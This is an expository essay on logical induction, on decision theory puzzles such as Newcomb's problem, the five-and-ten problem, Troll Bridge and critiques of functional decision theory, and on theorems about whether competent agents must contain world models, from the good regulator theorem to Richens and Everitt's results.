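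The algorithm's trust in mathematics has a limit similar to that of Weaver's machine. For any computable function $f$, the price of "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most $f(n)$ characters" approaches \$1. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settles below \$1, because the theory can't prove it. The algorithm therefore violates Gaifman's condition, since the general statement remains uncertain even though each of its instances becomes certain.

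### What to believe today

Bill wants to know what to pay for his ticket now, but the theorems above all concern what happens as the number of days grows without limit. Another theorem shows that a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if we set all of its prices on day 23 to zero, or replace its prices on each of the first million days with any others we like. The criterion therefore doesn't exclude any set of beliefs that a person might hold over a lifetime, provided that the right beliefs would follow afterwards. It lets Bill pay 99 cents today for a ticket on the digit being a 9, which was the objection to Hacking's relaxed law.

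The algorithm is more specific than the criterion because it sets a definite price each day, but there is little reason to trust its early prices. On day $n$ it uses only the first $n$ traders on its list, so the prices depend on the arbitrary order of that list. Each day it also gives a price of 0 to all but finitely many sentences, including infinitely many theorems as simple as "1 + 1 = 2".

A better reply is that the guarantees are stronger than the phrase "in the limit" suggests. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices are off by more than 5 cents on only finitely many days, however far the proofs fall behind. Coherence in the limit provides no such guarantee. However, the theorem puts no bound on how many such days there are or when the last one comes. Critch's theorem about bounded FairBots likewise leaves the size of its threshold open.

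Defenders could also treat the criterion as a necessary condition. If a method of forming beliefs violates it, some efficient program could take unlimited money from anyone who used that method forever. A reasoner who always paid 99 cents for a bet on 9, at every remote position, would violate it. This seems right, and it makes the criterion useful for rejecting methods. But satisfying the criterion is little evidence that a method's present beliefs are any good. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that something can be done eventually, so assuming unlimited time makes their result weaker for anyone with limited time, whereas the same assumption made Turing's negative result stronger.

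*Logical Induction* (2016) calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and claims only that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning about logical facts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the same criterion and existence theorem, also calls it a partial solution. A stricter standard of efficiency, such as a limit of $n^2$ steps, would make the algorithm faster but its beliefs worse, because it would have to withstand fewer traders.

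The best evidence that the logical induction criterion captures something about good reasoning is how much follows from that single condition. "Logical Induction" lists 17 requirements for a good reasoner, many of them from earlier writers such as I. J. Good, Savage and Gaifman. It presents an algorithm designed to meet two of them, that it be computable and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and then proves that the algorithm meets formal versions of ten more. Passing these tests means more because other people had set many of them in advance, as with Tarski's condition on definitions of truth. But the algorithm satisfies formal versions of the requirements, and most of these versions hold only in the long run. Someone who thinks an asymptotic guarantee fails to address what matters about calibration will have the same objection to the others.

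Besides Gaifman's requirement, the algorithm fails two others outright. It is too inefficient to use, and it provides no way to choose which questions deserve more thought. Savage wanted a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking, but this one gives no guidance on whether Bill should spend an hour computing his digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the status of the last two requirements as interesting but unclear. One is that old evidence should be able to support a newly invented theory, as the known irregularity in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity. The other is that a reasoner should give sensible answers about impossible suppositions. For example, a mathematician can say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular, even though in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. An agent that runs a fixed program faces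 the same kind of question when it asks what would happen if that program gave a different output.

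## Newcomb's problem and what would happen if one chose otherwise

People usually know well enough what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised a choice for which this is hard to say, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The numbers here come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

Bill stands in front of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. He can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before he arrived, a predictor who has been right about such choices 99 per cent of the time predicted what he would do. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that he would take only that box, then left.

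### Three ways to do the sums

An evidential decision theorist works out how much Bill can expect to have, given that he makes each choice:

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

Taking one box looks far better. The predictor doesn't need to be very good, since taking one box pays more on average whenever she is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

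A causal decision theorist objects that Bill can't affect what is already in the opaque box. Let $p$ be his probability that it contains the million. The opaque box alone is then worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars, and both boxes are worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$ dollars. He gets \$1,000 more by taking both, whatever $p$ is.

Yudkowsky and Soares want Bill to treat his decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and to ask which output would lead to the best outcome. A reliable predictor must have some model of how Bill decides. They compare Bill and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. If Bill's function outputs "one box", the model's output was probably "one box" as well, so the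 opaque box is probably full. Functional decision theorists therefore get the same figures as evidential decision theorists here and take one box.

The two theories recommend different choices in a case devised by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get this cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion. A smoker then has a 10.8 per cent chance of avoiding cancer, and a non-smoker has an 89.2 per cent chance. The expected value under evidential decision theory is therefore $109,000 for smoking and $892,000 for refraining, even though refraining doesn't prevent cancer. Causal decision theorists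 would smoke, and functional decision theorists would too, because a lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's decision.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | both boxes | smoke |
| **Evidential** | one box | refrain |
| **Functional** | one box | smoke |

Some evidential decision theorists avoid the bad result in the smoking lesion problem by arguing that an agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from giving in to it. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent following this version of the theory also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

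They support their combination of verdicts by imagining two binding contracts. A causal decision theorist would sign a contract to take one box if he could do so before the prediction, because his signature would cause the predictor to fill the box. He would refuse to sign a contract not to smoke, because signing it wouldn't remove a lesion. The two cases therefore differ in a way that matters to a causal decision theorist too. But Bill is choosing after the prediction has been made, and he was never offered a contract.

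### Whether the two camps are playing different games

Nozick found that people divide almost evenly on the problem, with many on each side thinking that the others are just being silly. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, argue that each side reasons correctly about a different game. (Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.)

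Let $y$ be Bill's choice and $g$ the predictor's guess. There are two ways to split up the probability of a particular choice together with a particular guess:

$$P(y,g) = P(g \mid y)\,P(y) = P(y \mid g)\,P(g).$$

On the one-boxer's reading, the predictor controls $P(g \mid y)$, which describes how her guess depends on his choice, and Bill controls $P(y)$. If her guesses are accurate, he does best by taking one box with probability 1. On the two-boxer's reading, the predictor controls $P(g)$ and Bill controls $P(y \mid g)$. He doesn't know her guess, so his probability of making each choice has to be the same whatever she guessed, and he does best by taking both boxes with probability 1.

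Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose that Bill might choose either way and that his choice is independent of the guess. The chance that the predictor guessed correctly is then her overall chance of guessing "one box" when he takes one box, and her overall chance of guessing "both" when he takes both. These two chances add to 1, so they can't both be 99 per cent, or even 51 per cent. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's exact accuracy, which earlier writers had discussed at length, is irrelevant, and Newcomb's question has no answer until somebody specifies which game Bill is playing.

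If they are right, making the question precise has shown that it was ambiguous, as Carnap showed for "confirms". But many philosophers would deny that the story is ambiguous in this way. Both sides accept that in the story the predictor finished before Bill chose, and that Nozick set it up to exclude any influence from the choice back to the prediction.

The two-boxer's game also misdescribes causal decision theorists, who don't have to believe that Bill's choice is statistically independent of the guess. Bill can expect the opaque box to be empty, because he knows he is the kind of person who takes both boxes, and still take both because leaving the $1,000 wouldn't fill the other box. His reasoning requires only that his choice doesn't *cause* the guess. According to Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, evidential decision theorists judge an option by what it is evidence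 for, while causal decision theorists judge it by what the agent believes it would cause. Wolpert and Benford consider it an advantage that their solution doesn't mention causation, but a philosopher who thinks the dispute is about whether causation matters has reason to doubt that the solution addresses it.

Their result does rule out one muddled position, which assumes both that the predictor is reliable whatever Bill does and that he can vary his choice independently of her guess.

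### An agent that looks for proofs about itself

Two-boxers and one-boxers disagree about what to hold fixed when Bill supposes that he chooses otherwise. The supposition is harder even to state when the agent is a known program, because the program's output is a mathematical fact. Supposing that the program gives a different output is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337 instead of 7,336.

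Contributors to LessWrong tried to define the supposition in terms of proof. They represented the world as a program that computes the agent's payoff. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this program runs the agent's code twice, once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and once to determine which boxes the agent takes. The agent knows its own code and the world's. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I do A, I get U" and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Since both runs must give the same output, the agent can prove that it gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one.

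This definition uses neither causation nor correlation. One contributor noted that the world program could contain a different program in place of the agent's own code, as long as the agent can prove that the two always give the same output.

The definition fails in a much easier problem. An agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, with no predictor involved. The agent searches for a proof that taking the five pays more than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0".

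1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P is true too, like any conditional with a false first part.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's theory can prove this by inspecting the agent's code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five. (If its search has a limit, Critch's bounded version of the theorem gives the same result for a large enough limit.)

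The agent's reasoning is valid, and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the ten. The theory also proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10", which is true for the same reason. The argument that made two FairBots cooperate leaves this agent with $5 less than it could have had. When we ask what the agent would get if it took the ten, we mean something other than the "if" of standard logic, which makes every such claim true once the agent takes the five.

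A partial repair is to add a rule that the agent immediately does anything it proves it won't do. If its theory is consistent, it can then never prove that it will leave a particular note behind, because the proof would make it take that note. So it can no longer prove absurd conditionals just by proving that their first halves are false.

Such a rule doesn't solve the problem in Demski's *Troll Bridge*. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, 0 if it stays where it is, and −10 if the bridge explodes. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's theory is inconsistent. Suppose the theory proves "if I cross, the bridge explodes". The agent would then cross only if its theory also proved something that contradicts this, which would make the theory inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing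 does lead to one. The theory can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent stays where it is. If the theory is consistent, the agent could have crossed safely.

The theory leads to this conclusion without a proof that the agent will stay. Its account of what would happen if the agent crossed seems backwards. Any observer would say that if a consistent agent crossed, it would still be consistent, and the troll would leave it alone.

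Agents that reason with probabilities have a related problem. Demski imagines an agent whose program will make it turn left, and which has become almost certain of this. If it did turn right, the most likely explanation would be a hardware fault. When the agent considers turning right towards a grocery store, it should weigh the value of the groceries, but it weighs the damage a fault might do and so prefers to turn left.

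### What functional decision theory leaves undefined

A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it doesn't give. Functional decision theory relies on such claims because Bill has to consider what would happen if his decision function gave each possible output, and it gives only one. The theory's developers haven't defined logical counterfactuals. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares write that a full specification "will require a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity", though they add that classic decision problems don't need one.

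Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is easy to apply to Newcomb's problem. In the story, the predictor models Bill, so when they consider a different choice by Bill, they change the model's output too. The person applying the theory therefore decides by inspection which parts of the world change. The five-and-ten agent is an attempt to make a program do this by itself, and it goes wrong even in a problem with no predictor.

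"Algorithmic similarity" is no easier. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Nick Beckstead asked how many extra votes a person should expect their candidate to get if they decide to vote, given that some other voters reason similarly. Demski answered that he would estimate how strongly the other voters' decisions correlate with his. This is the evidential decision theorist's answer, which functional decision theory was supposed to improve on.

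The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He knows of no good model for supposing something mathematically impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If Bill reasoned this way from a false claim about his function's output, he could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain a million, and that it would contain a round square.

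Bill could try to keep his other mathematical beliefs while making the false supposition. But elementary arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so he would be certain of both the arithmetic and something it rules out. His degrees of belief would then break the laws of probability, which the theory's defenders wanted to use. Schwarz also asks whether Bill, when he supposes a different output in this problem, should hold fixed the function's output in another problem where it differs. If he doesn't, he might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act there.

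Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is at least possible. He doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares need an impossible supposition instead.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, complained more generally in a podcast interview that nobody had written up these theories with the precision and rigour of the work on causal and evidential decision theory. She was unsure whether they included a real competitor or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

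Defenders concede much of this. In the MIRI/OP exchange, Garrabrant calls the paper a "not-fully-formal attempt" to persuade philosophers that an agent should identify with its algorithm instead of its body. Demski describes functional decision theory as a framework covering several theories, and has said elsewhere that its vagueness was partly deliberate. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a more recent defence, also accepts that the theory is under-defined but argues that well-defined variants can do what it was meant to do.

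Causal decision theorists' trouble with suppositions also helps the defenders. If the laws of nature and the past together determine that Bill will take both boxes, then his taking one requires a different past or different laws. Causal decision theorists want the intuitive answer when Bill bets on whether certain deterministic laws are true, and they want him to take both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on those same laws. Fusco discusses an argument by Adam Elga that no way of supposing that Bill acts otherwise gives them both results.

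Causal decision theory is unfinished too, but its supporters have published several detailed accounts of what it means to suppose that an agent does something else, and critics like Elga can test them. Functional decision theorists have no agreed account that critics could similarly test, and logical induction hasn't supplied one.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, thinks the search is confused. In a discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she argued that nobody can separate the question of how an agent decides from the question of how it learned its picture of the world. If Bill meets the predictor every day, he can try both options. He averages $990,000 on days when he takes one box and $11,000 on days when he takes both. Any ordinary learning program would settle on one box because it earns more. It would come to treat taking one box as the cause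 of the million, regardless of the actual physical causes.

Demski agreed that learning is important but asked what happens when an agent reaches its last Newcomb problem. The agent has no future rewards to protect, so it has an incentive to take both boxes, and a predictor who can foresee this will leave the opaque box empty. Kosoy's proposal answers a practical version of Newcomb's question very well, but it does so by repeating the game. Nash objected in 1950 to using a repeated prisoner's dilemma to draw conclusions about a single one.

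### The best policy and the rational act

Even a complete theory of logical counterfactuals might not settle whether Bill should take one box. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case that makes this clearer in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Bill has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if he takes it he will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs him $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated Bill and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that he would take the right one. Her chance of error was one in a trillion trillion. Bill can see the bomb, and he is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn what he does.

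Functional decision theory tells him to take the left box. Consider the policies he could have had before the prediction. If his policy is to take the left box even when he sees a bomb there, the bomb will almost certainly be absent, and he dies only if the predictor makes a mistake. If his policy is to take the right box, he pays $100. Let $D$ be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for him as burning to death. The policy of taking the left box is better on average if

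$$10^{-24} \times D < 100,$$

which means that $D$ is less than $10^{26}$ dollars. Unless death is worse for Bill than that, the theory tells him to take the bomb.

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy what he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that someone who is certain of their situation and of the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. Bill knows what will happen if he takes each box, so by this principle he should pay the $100.

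In Schwarz's milder example, someone threatens to ruin you by revealing an indiscretion unless you make a single payment of $1. Functional decision theorists refuse to pay, because blackmailers who are good at prediction rarely threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this advice "insane", because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

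Defenders reply that people who follow their theory do better. One reader told Schwarz that the cases in which they do worse are either impossible or much rarer than those in which they do better. Schwarz agreed that selfish agents who refuse to pay often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is to compare how agents who follow each theory do in each decision problem, however they got into it. By that test, the person who pays $1 does better than the person who is ruined.

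Another reader argued that a person facing the blackmailer can't assume they are real, because they might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing prevents the blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The reader's argument has more force in the bomb case, where the predictor did run a simulation. If the simulation had the same experiences as Bill, he can't easily tell which of the two he is. But functional decision theory would give him the same advice if an equally reliable predictor had worked from notes, which don't have experiences.

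*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that critics overlook the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. On this view, once we grant the assumption, the answer to Newcomb's problem must be to take one box. But critics can grant it, because they deny that the dependence matters to what Bill should do after the prediction.

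The change-of-subject objection is strongest here. Functional decision theory may correctly identify the best policy to have, but Bill asked which act is rational now. MacAskill suspected that the theory's defenders were looking for the best *decision procedure*, a method for an agent to follow, whereas causal and evidential decision theorists propose *criteria of rightness*, which state what makes an act rational. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran thinks that causal and functional decision theory correctly answer different questions. He compares them to utilitarian theories that judge single acts and those that judge general rules. The best rule can require an act that isn't the best one available.

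Causal decision theorists can accept everything the defenders say about policies. If asked to build a machine that would face predictors, most of them would build one that takes one box, because building it that way would make it rich. Schwarz describes a family of theories that start from this idea and count the resulting acts as rational. He includes functional decision theory and an earlier theory by Justin Fisher based on evaluating dispositions.

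*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A reader replied that this was trying to "define your way to victory". The reader has a point, because someone who wonders what to do in Newcomb's problem may not have decided whether they are asking about an act or a policy, and the blogger can't settle that by definition. The bomb case helps because almost everyone who considers it knows which question they are asking.

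Functional decision theory also doesn't quite describe the best policy for the agent. Suppose that having children would make me miserable, and that my father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, I would probably not exist. I would rather exist and be miserable, so under the theory I should have children. Schwarz points out that no policy of mine could have affected my father's decision, so an engineer who wanted to give me the best possible policy would have me remain childless.

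### Commitment theory and the word "rational"

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, proposes accepting the objection. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to commit to refusing blackmail. Schmied suggests making a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who had made this commitment might take the box with the bomb because they are loyal to their earlier self, without claiming that it was the rational act. Decision theorists could keep studying rational choice, and "commitment theorists" could study how we should bind our future selves to act irrationally.

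Yudkowsky pointed out in reply to the essay that a causal decision theorist who makes this commitment today doesn't become a functional decision theorist, because the commitment can only affect later predictions. If the predictor examined Bill yesterday, Bill has no causal reason to bind himself today to take one box. Schmied answers that this makes no difference to humans in practice, because nobody has yet predicted any of us accurately enough. A reader also doubted that the commitment would cover the bomb, and said they would have committed to not dying.

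Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected that Schmied was giving up too much. Because "rational" is one of the words we use for what we should do, Dai thinks we shouldn't say people ought to make themselves irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account on which we should be rational all the time. He also worried that a compromise meant to win people over would leave everyone more confused about the concept later. Schmied agreed that the new name was mainly a way to start a conversation and doesn't think it works in the end. Justifying taking the bomb as the *correct* act requires claiming, for instance, that the person looking at it is almost certainly not real.

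Both camps have relied heavily on how their verdicts feel. Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the judgement that I should do A only claims that I have decisive reasons to do A, so it can't be one of those reasons. A strong intuition can help us discover reasons, but we should then judge those reasons. He applies this to two cases. People think the agent should smoke because deciding isn't about "managing the news", and they think twins should cooperate because their choices are logically guaranteed to match. But acting on such a guarantee also sounds like managing the news. Functional decision theorists avoid the conflict by saying that an agent *is* its algorithm, wherever it runs. DiGiovanni suspects that many of them adopted this view to get the verdict they wanted.

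By this standard, the horror of burning to death doesn't refute functional decision theory, and the million dollars in Newcomb's problem doesn't support it. MacAskill's argument does fairly well, because Guaranteed Payoffs is a reason and not just a verdict. DiGiovanni gives a similar principle as an example of a reason that is compelling without further support: if A would certainly cause better consequences than B, you should prefer A. A functional decision theorist will reject that principle as stated, but at least the two sides would then be arguing about the principle instead of the bomb case.

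DiGiovanni's advice seems too strict for the five-and-ten problem. Everyone can see that the agent should take the ten, and that judgement was enough to show the definition was wrong before anyone had a better one. We can trust this judgement because we can run the program and count the money. Nobody can check the judgement about the bomb this way, because the two sides disagree about which agents to count.

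### A longer list of problems

Dai, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, thinks that MIRI may have made a mistake by presenting functional decision theory as a clear advance. Philosophers might have been more interested if MIRI had presented the work as evidence that the subject is more puzzling than anyone had realized. Before, there was one major open problem, which was Newcomb's. Dai lists seven more and isn't sure that the updateless approach is even on the right track:

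- People care about themselves in particular. Someone about to be copied may care equally about both future copies, but afterwards each copy cares more about itself. Updateless decision theory assumes that agents have no such values.
- Agents can gain by committing themselves before their rivals do, which tempts them to commit before they have thought. It isn't clear how an agent could ignore what it has learned by reasoning, as well as what it has learned by observation.
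- The theory treats rival views about how to reason from one's own existence as different preferences, and it doesn't explain where those preferences come from.
- Causal decision theorists do better than everyone else in a population made up mostly of agents who cooperate with their own kind, if nobody can tell them apart.
- Game theory becomes more confusing in general.
- The theory assumes that agents can read their own source code, which humans can't do.
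- Nobody knows how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, or whether they would lead to reasonable decisions.

Bill and Rose's payoffs illustrate the fourth problem. Suppose that 90 per cent of a population cooperates, 10 per cent defects, and members meet in random pairs. A cooperator averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and a defector averages 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. The cooperators still do better than the 1 each they would get if they all defected. But the defectors, who follow the rival theory, do better still at the cooperators' expense, which is awkward for a theory whose main support is that its followers do better.

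Only some items on Dai's list sharpen an old question. Philosophers already argued about self-interest and personal identity, and "game theory is more confusing" hardly states a problem. But the fourth and seventh items come with small, exact examples, such as the population above and the two banknotes, so anyone who proposes a theory can work out what it implies for these examples. In 1969 people could argue about "if Bill took one box" without noticing that they had no general account of such conditionals. The five-and-ten agent shows that this account was missing, which is progress because it exposes a hidden assumption. It also gives future accounts a test whose right answer nobody disputes.

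Formalizing the problem has not helped Bill decide how many boxes to take. Most of the exact examples concern programs that can inspect their own code, but Bill doesn't know what function he computes or how closely the predictor's model resembles it. This difficulty is the sixth item on the list, and Dai knows of no settled way for a human to reason about it.

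## Whether a competent agent must contain a model of its world

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that anyone who reliably predicts Bill must have some model of how he decides. People often assume that acting well requires a model too. The informal question is whether an agent that acts well across many situations must have an internal model of how its world works.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on agency, came to the question by thinking about bacteria. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he noted that biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and using it to make decisions. Their own models of the bacterium are simple dynamical ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents can do without internal models, because the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour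 can come from loops of perception and action.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, gave the first well-known formal version of this question. They asked whether someone designing a regulator, say for the traffic around an airport, has to build a model first, and whether a brain has to do the same, and concluded that both must.

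In their setting, the system is in some state $s$, the regulator takes some action $r$, and the two together fix an outcome $z$. The regulator succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z).$$

This is zero when the outcome is always the same. By the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the state, $h: S \to R$, so it always does the same thing in the same state.

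Suppose a regulator controls a room, and this table gives the temperature that results from each action:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold** | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| **Mild** | 30° | 20° | 10° |
| **Hot** | 40° | 30° | 20° |

A regulator that heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools in hot weather keeps the room at 20°, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If the three kinds of weather are equally common and the regulator heats on only half of the cold days, the room is at 20° five-sixths of the time and at 10° otherwise, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Shifting probability from a less common outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never alternates, in the same state, between actions that have different results. It may alternate between two identical heaters, but the simplest optimal regulator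 doesn't.

The "model" here is a list of three instructions. It leaves out how heating affects a room and how one day's weather leads to the next. Some "models" contain even less. Suppose the weather is calm or windy, and a caretaker can bolt a door or leave it loose. A bolted door stays shut in either weather, so a caretaker who always bolts it achieves zero entropy. His action is a constant function of the weather, so he is a model of the weather under this definition, even though he never observes it.

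The word "every" in the title is also wrong. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters does as well as any other, but its action isn't a function of the state. Conant and Ashby conceded this and called such regulators unnecessarily complex.

Conant and Ashby also changed what they meant by "good", starting with a set of good outcomes but switching to low entropy for the theorem. A commenter on Wentworth's later post about the theorem imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only sometimes, while one that does nothing gets the same result every day and so has lower entropy. Another commenter replied that "regulator" here means something that keeps outcomes regular, as the paper states. That is a fair defence of the proof, but consistent outcomes aren't enough for an airport's designers, who want the planes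 to land safely.

Conant and Ashby saw part of the danger. They remarked that "model" and "isomorphism" have so many possible definitions that adjusting them could seemingly make almost any claim true, including their title. They still thought their own case was worth stating, and declared that model-making was now compulsory. Many readers took the title literally. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* lists it as a law of cybernetics, with "(contain)" added after "be". The paper had over 1,700 citations by the time of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). In Carnap's terms, the formal version was exact and simple but failed on similarity, which readers could not tell from the title.

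### Memory and a later choice of goals

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that the regulator in the proof sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. In his first repair, the regulator receives only instrument readings and must maximize expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it used only the probability of each state given the readings. But a device that maps readings directly to actions, without calculating any probabilities, could behave the same way.

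Wentworth gave the regulator a memory to show that something inside it must be a model. The regulator receives some information and stores only part of it. Later it learns which "game" it is playing and has to act on what it stored.

For example, suppose Rose reads a barometer in the morning and can keep one short note. In the evening, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains the next day. The barometer has four readings. Two of them mean an 80 per cent chance of rain, one means 50 per cent and one means 20 per cent. If the ticket always costs 60 cents, she should buy it only at 80 per cent, so her note can just read "buy" or "don't buy". If it might cost either 60 or 30 cents, her note has to distinguish all three chances, because a 30-cent ticket is worth buying at 50 per cent but not at 20. If the note is also as short as possible, it won't distinguish the two readings that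 both mean 80 per cent, so it will record exactly the chance of rain, in whatever code she likes.

In general, Wentworth proved that the memory must match the probabilities of the system's states, one to one, under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
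- Whenever two readings imply different probabilities, some later game has different best choices for them.

The last condition brings the result closest to the informal question, which is about acting well in many situations. If the ticket price were fixed, Rose would need only a yes or a no. The memory condition also helps, because it places the model inside the agent. The condition about storing little is harder to justify. Without it, Rose could write down the barometer reading and look up what to do at each price without working out a chance of rain. Her note would contain enough information to calculate that chance, but it would hardly count as a model.

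Commenters hoped to apply the theorem to neural networks, treating the training data as the first information, the weights as the memory and new inputs as the later games. One of them admitted that real training data may not be varied enough to meet the last condition. It seems just as doubtful that a trained network meets the theorem's requirements of optimal decisions and minimal memory.

### Agents that cope with changed surroundings

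*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) asks what an agent must have learned if it still does well after its surroundings change. The agent observes some variables and makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, that doesn't affect the environment. The environment is a causal network, which specifies each variable's direct causes and how its probabilities depend on them. A "shift" changes some variable from outside, for instance by fixing it at a particular value. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no chance to practise under it.

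They proved that if the agent decides optimally after every shift of this kind and every random mixture of such shifts, its decisions determine the whole causal network behind its utility, except in finely balanced cases that almost never occur. If the agent does slightly worse than the optimum, the recovered network has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may omit weak causal links.

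The method is to find the point at which a decision changes. Suppose a doctor scores 1 for treating a sick patient or for sending a healthy one home, and 0 otherwise. To find the proportion $p$ of her patients she takes to be sick, we tell her that each patient has, with probability $q$, already taken a drug that always cures the disease. The chance that a patient is sick is then $(1-q)p$, and she should stop treating when it falls below a half. If she stops at $q = 0.375$, then $0.625p = 0.5$, so $p$ is 0.8. We can repeat this for a ward where contaminated water has infected everyone with something else. If she now stops at a different point, the infection must affect how common the disease is.

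This result is much closer to the informal question than the 1970 theorem is. The recovered model includes causes, and the proof doesn't limit the agent's memory. But the agent has to cope with changes to every variable that matters, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt also proved that, conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes. Robustness of this kind is therefore nearly equivalent to having a causal model, so anyone who doubts that an agent has one should also doubt that it is this robust. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have part of the model.

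They also expected the theorem to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, a case called mediation. The title of a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims that agents learn causal world models "even under mediation".

### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with some probability $p$ that never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A "world model" here is a set of estimates $\hat{p}$, one for each of these probabilities, which a planner would need to predict the results of its actions.

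A goal is a sequence of steps such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that for any such agent with $n$ above 1, its choices of action determine a world model with

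$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

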